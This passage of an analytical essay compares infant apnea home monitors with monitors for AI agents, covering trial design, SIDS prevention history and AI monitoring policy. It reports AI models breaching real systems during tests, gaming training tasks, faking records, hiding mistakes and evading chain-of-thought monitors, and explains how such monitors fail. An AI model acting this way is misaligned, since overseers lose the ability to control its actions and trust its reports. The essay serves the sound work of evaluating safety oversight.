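n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, which limits how often a useless monitor would seem to have an effect. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, which is the trial's chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the last term is the square of the difference researchers want to detect.

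For a monitor that halves a risk of 2 in 1,000, p₁ is 0.002 and p₂ is 0.001:

n = 7.84 × (0.001996 + 0.000999) ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 23,500

| Risk without a monitor | Share of deaths the monitor prevents | Babies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 1,000 (five times the 1986 average) | Half | 4,700 |
| 2 per 1,000 (1986 average) | Half | 23,500 |
| 33.3 per 100,000 (2019 average) | Half | 141,000 |
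| 2 per 1,000 | A fifth | 176,000 |
| 33.3 per 100,000 | A fifth | 1,060,000 |

At today's risk of SIDS, a trial would need about 282,000 babies to detect a halving of deaths. That agrees with the estimate of "hundreds of thousands" that the paediatrician Rachel Moon gave to Undark. However rare the deaths are, the trial needs about 47 in the group without monitors and 23 or 24 in the group with them, so when SIDS becomes six times rarer, the trial has to be six times larger.

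These figures also assume that every family uses the monitor. If the monitor halves the risk when used perfectly but half of the families don't use it, the risk in the group given monitors falls by only 25 percent. At a risk of 2 in 1,000, the trial would then need 110,000 babies in each group instead of 23,500.

In 1986 a trial of high-risk babies was feasible, though it would have needed many hospitals. A trial in the general population today would be extremely expensive for a small possible gain. Trials are much easier when the outcome is more common, as with home monitors that record contractions in pregnant women. In *Monitoring women at risk for preterm labor*, Dyson, Danbe and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 2,422 women to weekly contact with a nurse, daily contact with a nurse, or daily contact and a monitor.

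Dyson and colleagues found that neither daily contact with a nurse nor the monitor improved pregnancy outcomes, but the monitor seems to have led to more treatment. Among the women with monitors, 19 percent received drugs to prevent early labour, compared with 14 percent of those with daily contact alone and 12 percent of those with weekly contact. The trial could separate the monitor's effect from the nurse's only because one group had daily contact but no monitor.

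### Staged incidents for AI monitors

A developer can create the event that its monitor is supposed to stop. It could build a copy of a company's systems, fill it with invented records, and instruct an agent to steal them. If it switched the monitor on for a random half of the attempts and let every attempt run to the end, it could compare how often the theft succeeded with and without the monitor. If 80 percent of attempts succeeded without the monitor and 40 percent with it, the trial would need about 20 attempts per group by the same formula.

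Nobody could do this with infants, and a test on a mannequin, like the one that wore the Goldilocks suit, leaves out the parents who would have to wake and respond. An AI test can include the human response if the staff on duty receive the staged flags mixed with real ones and can't tell which are which. The test would then measure whether the theft fails, which is closer to protective value than whether the monitor raises a flag.

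Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers comes fairly close to this design. The testers allowed 910 of the dangerous commands, while the classifier would have allowed 116 of the same ones, so replacing the testers with it would have cut the number of dangerous commands that ran by 87 percent. The study compares the classifier with a careless human check rather than with no check, and it leaves out what the commands would have done in real use. Neither this result nor OpenAI's counts of alerts compares actual damage with and without a monitor.

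A staged result carries over to real use only if the staged incidents resemble the real ones. Suppose a monitor stops 90 percent of clumsy thefts but only 20 percent of disguised ones. In a test where four fifths of the thefts are clumsy, it stops 76 percent overall. If four fifths of real thefts are disguised, it stops only 34 percent. Because the total depends on the mix of incidents, a developer should also publish results for each kind.

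People also tend to stage incidents they have already thought of. An agent told to steal data may write openly about the theft in its chain of thought, while one that decides to steal without being told may not. A model might also recognise the test and behave differently. Developers can reduce these problems by replaying real incidents and asking outsiders to design some of the tests, but they cannot know how well the tests represent an incident nobody has seen yet.

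### Random assignment in ordinary use

To measure protection against real incidents, a developer has to compare real sessions. The safest place to start is low-risk work with good backups, where the agent has no access to private data. The developer could run the same monitor on every session but randomly assign what happens when it flags an action. In one group the monitor would only record the flag, in a second it would alert a person, and in a third it would block the action.

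The silent group shows what happens after a flag when nobody intervenes. Suppose 1,000 sessions in the silent group contain a flag and 60 of them end in damage. In the blocking group, another 1,000 sessions contain a flag and 20 end in damage, because some agents find another way to do the same thing. The monitor has blocked something in 1,000 sessions but prevented damage in only 40. In the 940 silent-group sessions that ended without damage, the flag may have been false, or a backup or second safeguard may have prevented the damage.

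Staff should still act on any flag that suggests serious harm, whichever group the session is in. This makes the trial acceptable, but it means the trial can't measure whether the monitor protects against the most serious incidents.

The developer also has to count damage without relying on the monitor. Suppose each group has 100 incidents and users report 20 percent of them. Only one group has a monitor, which detects 90 percent of the incidents but stops none. Staff who add up all known incidents will find 92 in the monitored group and 20 in the other, so the monitor will appear to have made things worse. A fairer measure would be one that both groups record in the same way, such as files restored from backup or hours spent on repairs.

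An AI developer has far more sessions than a hospital has babies. If 1 session in 10,000 causes damage and the monitor halves that, the trial needs about 470,000 sessions in each group, and OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions in five months. The true requirement is higher because sessions from the same team resemble one another. Statisticians multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

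where m is the number of sessions per team and ρ measures how similar a team's sessions are, from 0 to 1. If whole teams are assigned together, with 100 sessions each and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs almost twice as many sessions. With 1,000 sessions per team it needs eleven times as many.

Assigning whole teams may still be better than assigning single sessions. A user who runs into blocks in half of their sessions may start to work differently in all of them. The developer may also retrain the model using what it learns from the flags, which would make the unmonitored sessions safer too. The difference between the groups would then be small, even though the monitor had helped both. If teams give monitored agents more work, the developer should compare total damage per team as well as damage per session.

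### Stepwise introduction and other comparisons

A developer that does not want to withhold a monitor from anyone for long can introduce it in steps. It might divide its customers into six groups and switch on the monitor for one group each month, in random order. Every group gets the monitor within six months, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison.

The comparison has to be between groups in the same month. Suppose there are 100 incidents in the first month and the number falls by 10 percent a month because the agents are improving. If the developer switches on a useless monitor for everyone after three months, the next three months will have 27 percent fewer incidents than the first three. Anyone who simply compared the two periods would credit the monitor with the whole improvement, much as Spitzer suspected that home monitoring had contributed to the fall in SIDS. AI models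 change so often that this mistake would be easy to make.

Some monitors give each action a suspicion score and block actions that score above a limit. If the limit is 80, actions that score 79 and 81 are probably very similar, but the monitor blocks only the second. Comparing the damage that follows actions just below and just above the limit therefore helps estimate how much damage blocking prevents, without withdrawing protection from anyone. The estimate applies only to borderline actions, so it reveals little about the most suspicious ones.

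Developers can also compare the monitor's findings with incidents found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or reports from outside security teams. Suppose the monitor finds 60 incidents, customers report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitor has then found two thirds of the incidents customers reported. If it has found the same share of all incidents, there were 90 in total, of which 20 appear on neither list.

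This assumes that the two lists are independent. An obvious incident is more likely to appear on both, so the estimate of 90 is probably too low. The method measures how much the monitor detects, so a developer would still need one of the other comparisons to find out how much harm it prevents. Outside reports are still worth collecting for any trial, because they measure damage without relying on the monitor.

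### Where these tests fail for catastrophes

A randomised trial cannot measure how well a monitor protects against a very rare disaster. To detect a halving of the incident rate, a trial needs about 47 incidents in the group without the monitor, whatever kind of incident it counts. If one session in a billion led to a catastrophe, the trial would need 47 billion sessions in each group. Nobody should run such a trial, because about 70 catastrophes would have to happen across the two groups before it gave an answer.

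Introducing the monitor to one group at a time also fails if no group has a catastrophe before or after getting it, because there is no difference to measure. Studying actions that score near the limit does not help either, because it provides information only about borderline actions. Comparing two lists of incidents is useless when both are empty.

Staged incidents are the only one of these methods that can cover catastrophes. A developer can stage an agent's attempt to copy itself to outside computers or to disable its own monitor, and see whether the monitor and the staff stop it. The result shows how well they handle the attempts the testers thought of, but not how often such attempts will happen or whether a more capable model would use a method the testers missed.

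Trials on ordinary damage can give some evidence that a monitor would prevent severe harm, if both would happen in the same way. A classifier that reliably stops agents from deleting folders without permission will probably also stop one from deleting a hospital's records with the same command. It may not stop an agent that first switches the classifier off.

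## What did reduce infant deaths: prevention compared with detection

SIDS became much rarer in the 1990s, mainly because parents changed how they put babies to bed. This was prevention, which removed a cause of harm and so protected babies even when nobody was watching. A home monitor relies on detection, so it can help only if it detects each emergency as it begins and someone intervenes in time.

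### How researchers found the danger of front sleeping

The discovery came from interviews with parents, not recordings of breathing. In a case-control study, researchers compare babies who died with living babies of about the same age from the same area, and look for differences in how their families cared for them. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 40 studies of sleeping position, nearly all of them case-control studies.

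One study compared 67 babies who had died of SIDS in Avon, England, from 1987 to 1989 with 131 living babies. Of the babies who died, 93 percent usually slept on their front, compared with 58 percent of the living babies. The odds of front sleeping were therefore about 13 to 1 among the babies who died (93 ÷ 7) and 1.4 to 1 among the others (58 ÷ 42). Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of nearly 10. Because SIDS is rare, this means front sleeping multiplies the risk by roughly 10, if nothing else explains the difference.

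A cause also has to be common before removing it can save many lives:

share of deaths prevented = share of victims exposed to the cause × (odds ratio − 1) ÷ odds ratio

This gives 83 percent for front sleeping in Avon. In the earlier study of 180,017 infants, proven apnea multiplied the risk by a similar factor, but only 1 percent of the SIDS victims had it.

The 83 percent figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the odds ratio is entirely causal and every parent changes the baby's sleeping position. In practice, SIDS fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries after campaigns against front sleeping.

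### What the evidence showed by 1970

Doctors had suspected front sleeping long before. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at that time slept in other positions. A short campaign against front sleeping followed. The next year a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, and reported that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He rejected the suffocation theory and complained that it made parents feel guilty.

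By the mid-1950s many baby-care books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* switched from favouring back sleeping in its 1955 edition to favouring front sleeping in 1956. Spock later gave the reason that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence for this. Some books continued to recommend front sleeping until 1988.

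Two case-control studies, from London and Northern Ireland, had measured sleeping position by 1970. When Gilbert and colleagues combined them, the odds ratio of death for front compared with back sleeping was 2.93, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. The combined result is statistically significant but imprecise, and the studies had weaknesses. In London, coroners recorded the position in which each dead baby was found, while health visitors recorded the usual position of living babies. Froggatt, who published the Northern Irish study, doubted his result because it was significant only for the usual position.

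By 1970 there was evidence that front sleeping was dangerous, but nobody had put it together, so it would be too strong to say that doctors knew. That evidence was still better than the untested theory behind recommending front sleeping, and it should at least have prompted more studies. Instead, no study of the effect of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986. One large American study did find that 85 percent of SIDS victims had been on their front, but its author claimed, without any comparison data, that other babies slept that way just as often.

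The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also made the harm look smaller, because families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons. Suppose front sleeping triples a baby's risk, but the families who follow the advice start with half the risk of other families. Their babies would die only 1.5 times as often as babies who sleep on their backs. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect. The combined odds ratio for front compared with back sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later studies.

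Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice to put infants to sleep on their fronts led to 11,000 excess deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The calculation for England and Wales, which they call crude, assumes that SIDS deaths after the first month of life would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, the rate in the year after the British campaign. It also attributes the whole difference to sleeping position. Treating the total as deaths that a review in 1970 could have prevented further assumes that doctors and parents would have acted on the review within four years. The true number could be considerably lower and still be in the thousands.

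### The fall in deaths after 1990

The Avon study appeared in July 1990, and a national campaign in Britain began in November 1991. According to *Evidence Base for 2022 Updated Recommendations for a Safe Infant Sleeping Environment* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022), reports from Europe and Australia led the American Academy of Pediatrics to advise against front sleeping in 1992, and a national campaign followed in 1994. The share of American babies who slept on their backs rose from 17 percent in 1993 to 72 percent in 2007, according to a survey cited in *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012*.

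The American SIDS rate fell from 130.3 deaths per 100,000 births in 1990 to 33.3 in 2019, a drop of 74 percent. Part of this drop came from reclassification, because doctors and coroners began to record some deaths they would once have called SIDS as accidental suffocation in bed or unknown cause. A fairer measure is the combined rate of sudden unexpected infant death, which covers all three categories.

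| Year | SIDS deaths per 100,000 births | All sudden unexpected infant deaths per 100,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 130.3 | 154.6 |
| 2015 | 39.3 | 92.4 |
| 2019 | 33.3 | 90.1 |
| 2024 | about 37 | 93.6 |

The combined rate for 2024 comes from *Trends in SUID Rates by Cause of Death, 1990–2024*, a web page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The SIDS rate for that year is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 1,351 SIDS deaths in CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* by about 3.6 million births.

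Between 1990 and 2019 the SIDS rate fell by 97 per 100,000, but the rate of suffocation and other unexplained deaths rose by 32.5, so the combined rate fell by 64.5. If the true rate of those other deaths did not change, about a third of the fall in SIDS was reclassification and the rest was a real decline in deaths.

Most of the real improvement in the United States came before 1999. *National and State Trends in Sudden Unexpected Infant Death* (Erck Lambert, Parks and Shapiro-Mendoza, 2018) reports that SIDS fell by 51 percent and the combined rate by 45 percent from 1990 to 1998. From 1999 to 2015 SIDS fell by another 36 percent, but the combined rate fell by only 7 percent while recorded suffocation nearly tripled. *Changes in the classification of sudden unexpected infant deaths* (Malloy and MacDorman, 2005) found that increases in other causes accounted for about 90 percent of the fall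 in SIDS from 1999 to 2001. Reclassification was less of a problem in Canada, where *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* (Gilbert, Fell and colleagues, 2012) found that SIDS roughly halved between 1991 and 2005 without a matching rise in other causes.

A fall in infant deaths after a campaign is a before-and-after comparison, and the same design could make a useless AI monitor look effective. There is no randomised trial of sleeping position, and other changes in infant care may have helped. But the case for sleeping position is much stronger than the case Spitzer made for monitors. Studies had linked front sleeping to the deaths before the campaigns began, deaths fell in one country after another as front sleeping declined, and the change affected a large share of all babies, while only about 1 percent had monitors.

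Prevention has since stalled. The combined American rate was 93.9 in 1999 and is almost the same now, after a rise to 100.9 in 2022. *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (Erck Lambert, Parks and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,861 deaths from 2020 to 2024 and found unsafe sleeping conditions, such as soft bedding or a shared bed, in at least 73 percent. Some of these conditions are also common among babies who live, so they did not cause all of those deaths. Like a monitor, safe-sleep advice works only if tired parents use it every night.

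### Whether monitoring delayed the discovery

Critics of home monitors say the devices indirectly led to deaths by drawing money and attention away from better research. Palusci makes this argument about Steinschneider's apnea theory. Lucey's editorial supports the critics, but it is one editor's opinion and does not show what researchers would otherwise have studied.

The dates fit the claim fairly well. The gap in research on sleeping position, from 1970 to 1986, covers the years when the apnea theory took hold and monitors spread. The United States, where Healthdyne sold its monitors, also contributed little to the discovery. An American study gathered data on the sleeping position of 757 SIDS victims in 1978 and 1979, but the comparison based on these data, the earliest American one in the review by Gilbert and colleagues, was not published until 1992.

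Other facts fit less well. Doctors had been recommending front sleeping for well over a decade before anyone sold a home monitor. Researchers in several countries collected data on sleeping position during the 1970s and early 1980s but did not publish them for years. Lack of money is also a weak explanation, because a case-control study needs little more than interviews with a few hundred families.

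Gilbert and colleagues give five reasons for the delay, none of which involves monitors: few published studies, results that varied widely, the healthy adopter effect, studies that grouped side and back sleeping together, and a lack of systematic reviews of earlier work. Their review was not a history of research funding, so it does not rule out that monitors contributed. Even prompt publication of the American data might have done little to settle the question, because 81 percent of the victims and 72 percent of the living babies in that study slept on their front, an odds ratio of only about 1.7.

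Monitors probably took up attention in the United States that could have gone to sleeping position, but there is no good evidence that the role of sleeping position would have been discovered sooner without them. Grant records might show whether funders turned down studies of sleeping position while paying for studies of apnea.

### Preventing harm from AI agents

AI developers can prevent harm by limiting an agent's permissions, isolating its test environment, or changing how they train it. An agent that has no password for a customer database cannot use one to copy the data. An agent on a computer with no outside connection cannot send anything to the internet unless it first breaks out. These measures do not depend on recognising misbehaviour. A monitor that blocks actions before they run still counts as detection, because it has to recognise each dangerous attempt.

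Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several such measures. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Someone has to set up the block correctly, but after that it doesn't depend on anyone remembering it each night, as advice to parents does.

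Anthropic had already had a serious failure of this kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking skills. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environments, which an outside company had built, had left them connected to the internet.

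Anthropic found these incidents by searching its past tests, not through an alarm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day or so, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

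The search had missed some records, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first check picked out 9.2 million, and a Claude model reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The incidents were therefore detected three to seven months late, and only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is very likely right, since the models used a connection that was already open and did not have to break out.

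A monitor might also have missed the worst case. Anthropic later took a monitor that reviews an agent's work afterwards and ran it on the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried the company most. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model had written in its chain of thought that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50 percent. A model cannot reopen a closed network connection by reasoning convincingly.

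Isolation can fail too. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be closed. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every test and to run a monitor that can stop the test if the model goes beyond its permitted targets. The combination is sensible because the two safeguards are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

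#### Changing what the model learns

Permissions and isolation limit what a model can do, but not what it will try to do. Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring do not address why the models acted as they did. It suspects that the main cause is flawed training tasks, such as those a model can complete only by cheating, which may teach it to ignore limits elsewhere.

Developers can test a suspected cause of AI misbehaviour more directly than doctors could test sleeping position, because nobody could randomly assign babies to sleep face down. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, a model trained to cheat in this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that such training can cause the behaviour, but not proof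 that it caused the real incidents.

Anthropic also tested a remedy. It made some training tasks impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a model that started from the same partly trained version but had more of this and similar training. Each model received a score from 1 to 10 for how far it twisted evidence to justify what it was doing, with lower scores being better. The released model averaged about 4.1, and the model with more of the training averaged about 2.8.

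Early tasks of this kind existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but it left them out, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and because staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. Preventive measures often have drawbacks like these. Babies put to sleep on their backs, for example, sleep less than they do on their fronts.

Better training has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a simulated hacking test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 percent for two newer models. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Still, a developer could not rely on training alone.

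### Monitors as a source of knowledge

Supporters of monitoring can answer that nobody can remove a cause before finding it, and that researchers look for causes in monitor recordings. Recordings from infant monitors did help with this to some extent. Sodini and colleagues describe a 1993 study of 94 babies who had each had at least two apparent life-threatening events. The babies went home for about a month with recorders that saved about 20 minutes of signals around each alarm. The recordings revealed a potentially preventable mechanism in about 63 percent of the babies. Recordings from CHIME also gave researchers good reason to doubt the apnea theory.

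The recordings did not reveal the danger of front sleeping because they contained only breathing and heart rate. Researchers had to ask parents what position they had put the baby to bed in. They also had to ask the parents of healthy babies, because the high share of victims who had slept on their front meant little without a comparison.

The argument is stronger for AI, because the records include the agent's instructions, its permissions and everything it did. At Anthropic, detection has led directly to prevention. In February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, a sign that it was trying to raise its score. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. During a pause in April it flagged more than 10 percent of its training tasks as faulty, and put them back only after repairing them. It also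 says that regular monitoring was the main reason it fixed or removed many of the tasks in which Mythos 5 had excused risky acts as simulated.

Good records do not guarantee an answer. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the way Mythos 5 twisted evidence, even with access to the model's training. Flagged problems can also go unfixed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, so models kept training on those tasks.

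Developers could apply the case-control method to their own records. Suppose a company compares 40 incidents with 160 harmless sessions that used the same models for similar work. If the task was impossible in 30 of the incidents and 40 of the harmless sessions, the odds of an impossible task are 3 to 1 among the incidents and 1 to 3 among the harmless sessions, which gives an odds ratio of 9. By the earlier formula, removing impossible tasks might prevent two thirds of the incidents. The company could not have worked this out if it had kept only the flagged sessions, because it would not have known how common impossible tasks were in harmless ones.

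## When to use a monitor whose benefit is unproven

Parents of a fragile baby and companies that run AI agents both have to decide whether to use a monitor without knowing how much harm it prevents. The argument for using one anyway has four premises:

1. The harm is grave.
2. The monitor may help to prevent it.
3. The monitor costs little.
4. Nothing better is ready.

In the 1980s doctors applied this reasoning to a wide range of babies. They later limited it to a few groups, because its premises are much more plausible for some babies than for others.

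### The four premises

Nobody doubts that a baby's death is grave. But gravity alone would justify a monitor for every newborn, however small the chance that it would help. A better guide is the expected benefit:

expected benefit = chance that monitors work × share of deaths they prevent if they work × risk of death without one

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that monitors work, and that if they do, they prevent half of deaths. For an average American baby in 1986, with a SIDS risk of 2 in 1,000, the expected benefit is one life saved per 10,000 babies monitored. For babies who had stopped breathing in their sleep and seemed to need resuscitation, the death rate may have been as high as 10 percent. At that rate, the expected benefit is one life saved per 200 babies. The assumptions about monitors are invented, but as long as they are the same for both groups, the benefit is 50 times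 greater for the high-risk babies. Their parents can reasonably accept a burden from monitoring that would make little sense for a healthy baby.

With AI, the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task, as AISI warns. The first premise is therefore weak for an agent that edits a test program and strong for one that can change hospital records. A sceptic can point out that monitors mostly find small offences. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data and uploaded files to public websites without asking. None of this was a disaster, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

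The second premise is weak, since almost anything may help. It is especially weak for SIDS, because long pauses in breathing do not seem to lead to most of the deaths. It is stronger where doctors know what could kill the baby and the alarm responds to it. This is true for babies with central hypoventilation, a rare condition in which the brain does not drive breathing strongly enough, and for babies on ventilators, who are in danger if the machine fails.

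AI monitors can catch some misbehaviour, but they may be getting less reliable. In its *Safety overview*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

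OpenAI answers that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a good reason to worry less about Astra, but it doesn't show that the monitor helps. The second premise holds for agents that misbehave openly. Most known cases involve such agents, though hidden misbehaviour is harder to find.

The objection to the third premise is that monitoring always burdens someone. The NIH panel listed isolation, expense, difficulty finding childcare, depression and marital trouble among the strains on parents. Supporters can reply that monitoring lasts only a few months, and that a premature baby who still has apnea might otherwise spend more weeks in hospital.

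AI monitoring also has drawbacks. OpenAI calls the computing cost of monitoring Astra significant, and warned in *Path to Astra* that its checks may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A company can measure these drawbacks and decide whether to accept them. Developers can more easily overlook the extra risk they take when they give an agent more freedom because it is monitored. But a developer can switch on a monitor without changing the agent's permissions. The four premises support only that, and giving the agent wider access needs a separate argument.

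The fourth premise was never quite true of infants. In 1986 the panel listed drugs that stimulate breathing and a longer hospital stay as alternatives for some babies. Doctors can also look for the cause of a life-threatening event. According to the Italian guidelines *Apparent Life-Threatening Events (ALTE)* (Piumelli, Davanzo and colleagues, 2017), they find a cause in 50 to 70 percent of cases, often reflux, seizures or an infection. Once doctors began to recommend back sleeping, the premise was plainly false for healthy babies. It is more plausible for a baby who sleeps at home with a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, because the parents need to know at once if the tube blocks.

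AI developers have more alternatives. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Developers can also wait. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August 2026, when new security requirements were in place.

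Better training may help too. OpenAI tested whether models would attack off-limits security systems instead of doing a very hard task. The model Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests, and the model Astra in none. But the AI news site Transformer points out that Astra can tell when someone is evaluating it, so it may have held back partly because it recognised the test.

Transformer also quotes Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now." He and the security experts could both be right, since a company can restrict an agent and also monitor it. The fourth premise matters mainly when a monitor replaces something better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts monitoring as an extra layer of defence, but not as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to escape its restrictions.

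### How paediatricians narrowed the use of monitors

The 1986 panel had no adequate trial to guide it, so it sorted infants mainly by how much danger they were in.

| The panel's advice | Infants |
|---|---|
| Use a monitor or another treatment | Babies who needed vigorous stimulation or mouth-to-mouth resuscitation; premature babies who still had pathologic apnea when otherwise ready to go home; siblings of two or more SIDS victims; babies with certain conditions, such as central hypoventilation |
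| Do not monitor routinely | Normal babies; premature babies without apnea, apart from individual exceptions |
| Evidence inconclusive | Siblings of one SIDS victim; babies with milder life-threatening events; babies with a tracheostomy; babies whose mothers abused opiates or cocaine |

Where the evidence was inconclusive, the panel left the decision to the parents, because they would have to carry it out and live with the consequences. It wanted doctors to explain the possible benefits and burdens first, without making these families feel that a monitor was necessary. If parents refused a monitor that the doctor thought the baby needed, the doctor could accept their decision, keep the baby in hospital, find the family more help or, in rare cases, begin proceedings to remove the baby from the home. The panel also asked doctors and institutions to disclose financial conflicts of interest.

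The panel thought a family who began monitoring after a life-threatening event could stop once the baby had gone two to three months without an episode that needed vigorous stimulation or resuscitation. It preferred that doctors also see how the baby coped with an illness or a vaccination during that time. It warned that requiring a normal pneumogram first might prolong monitoring needlessly.

By 2003 the American Academy of Pediatrics had the CHIME results, and in *Apnea, sudden infant death syndrome, and home monitoring* it advised doctors not to prescribe monitors to prevent SIDS. Doctors could still consider one for a premature baby at high risk of repeated apnea, slow heart rate and low oxygen after leaving hospital. They could also consider one for a baby who depended on technology such as a tracheostomy, or who had an unstable airway, a rare disorder of breathing control, or chronic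 lung disease with symptoms.

The Academy recommended that doctors stop monitoring premature babies at about 43 weeks' postmenstrual age, roughly three weeks after the due date, or when extreme episodes stopped, whichever came later. A baby born at 32 weeks who went home at 36 would have a monitor for about seven weeks if the episodes had stopped by then. The Academy also recommended that every monitor have an event recorder. It wanted doctors to tell parents that nobody had proved that monitoring prevents sudden unexpected deaths, and to keep promoting measures that did lower the risk, such as back sleeping and avoiding tobacco smoke.

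The Academy shortened the panel's list and changed who was on it. Its recommendations left out siblings of SIDS victims, even in families that had lost two babies, presumably because preventing SIDS was no longer the purpose. Babies with a tracheostomy moved from the inconclusive group to the possible candidates. In later advice, which the family doctors' association AAFP lists on its website, the Academy rejects routine use but allows that monitors "might be of value for selected infants."

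The Academy reserved monitors for babies facing a known danger, and it limited how long premature babies should use them. These rules rest on expert consensus, and no randomised trial had shown that monitors helped in these narrower uses either.

### Conditions for an AI monitor

AI developers have no equivalent of the 2003 policy. The conditions in this table are inferences from the infant rules, and the last column is a judgement based on what developers published in 2025 and 2026.

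| Rule for infant monitors | Condition for an AI monitor | Do developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use them for named conditions, not to prevent SIDS | Name the harm that the monitor should prevent | Partly |
| Monitor only selected groups | Define which deployments the monitor covers | Largely, at OpenAI |
| Use an event recorder | Keep records that outsiders can check | Partly |
| Tell parents that prevention is unproven | Claim no more than the evidence supports | Mostly |
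| Run controlled studies, as the 1986 panel urged | Plan a test of whether the monitor reduces harm | Only for detection |
| Stop at a set age or when extreme episodes end | Set a date or result that ends or changes its use | Rarely |

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind named a fairly specific danger, that models might scheme against their developers. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 had a broader target, which included breaches of the company's security and compliance rules. A broad target helps uncover unexpected problems but makes it hard to tell whether the monitor has failed. The claim about out-of-control agents that monika_j and Hobbhahn want tested is narrower.

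OpenAI comes close to meeting the second condition. It says its monitors cover nearly all internal coding traffic and all outside use of Astra that involves tools. Doctors keep the monitored group small because monitoring burdens each additional family. A developer has less reason to limit monitoring, since each additional session mostly uses computing time.

Outsiders are beginning to get access to monitoring records. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. METR will have access to the monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to assess the monitors again. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI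 can ask the team to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Checking records can be expensive. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI processing to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments to analyse. Unlike a baby, an agent may also tamper with its own record. Henry notes that METR found successfully faked passages, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Developers therefore need to store records where agents cannot change them.

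OpenAI has been fairly candid about the limits of its monitors. It wrote that Astra's safeguards "cannot replace good alignment," and it published the tests in which the model evaded them. Some of its other results are easy to overinterpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra also reveals less in its chain of thought, so the monitor may have missed more. The count alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Astra misbehaved half as often.

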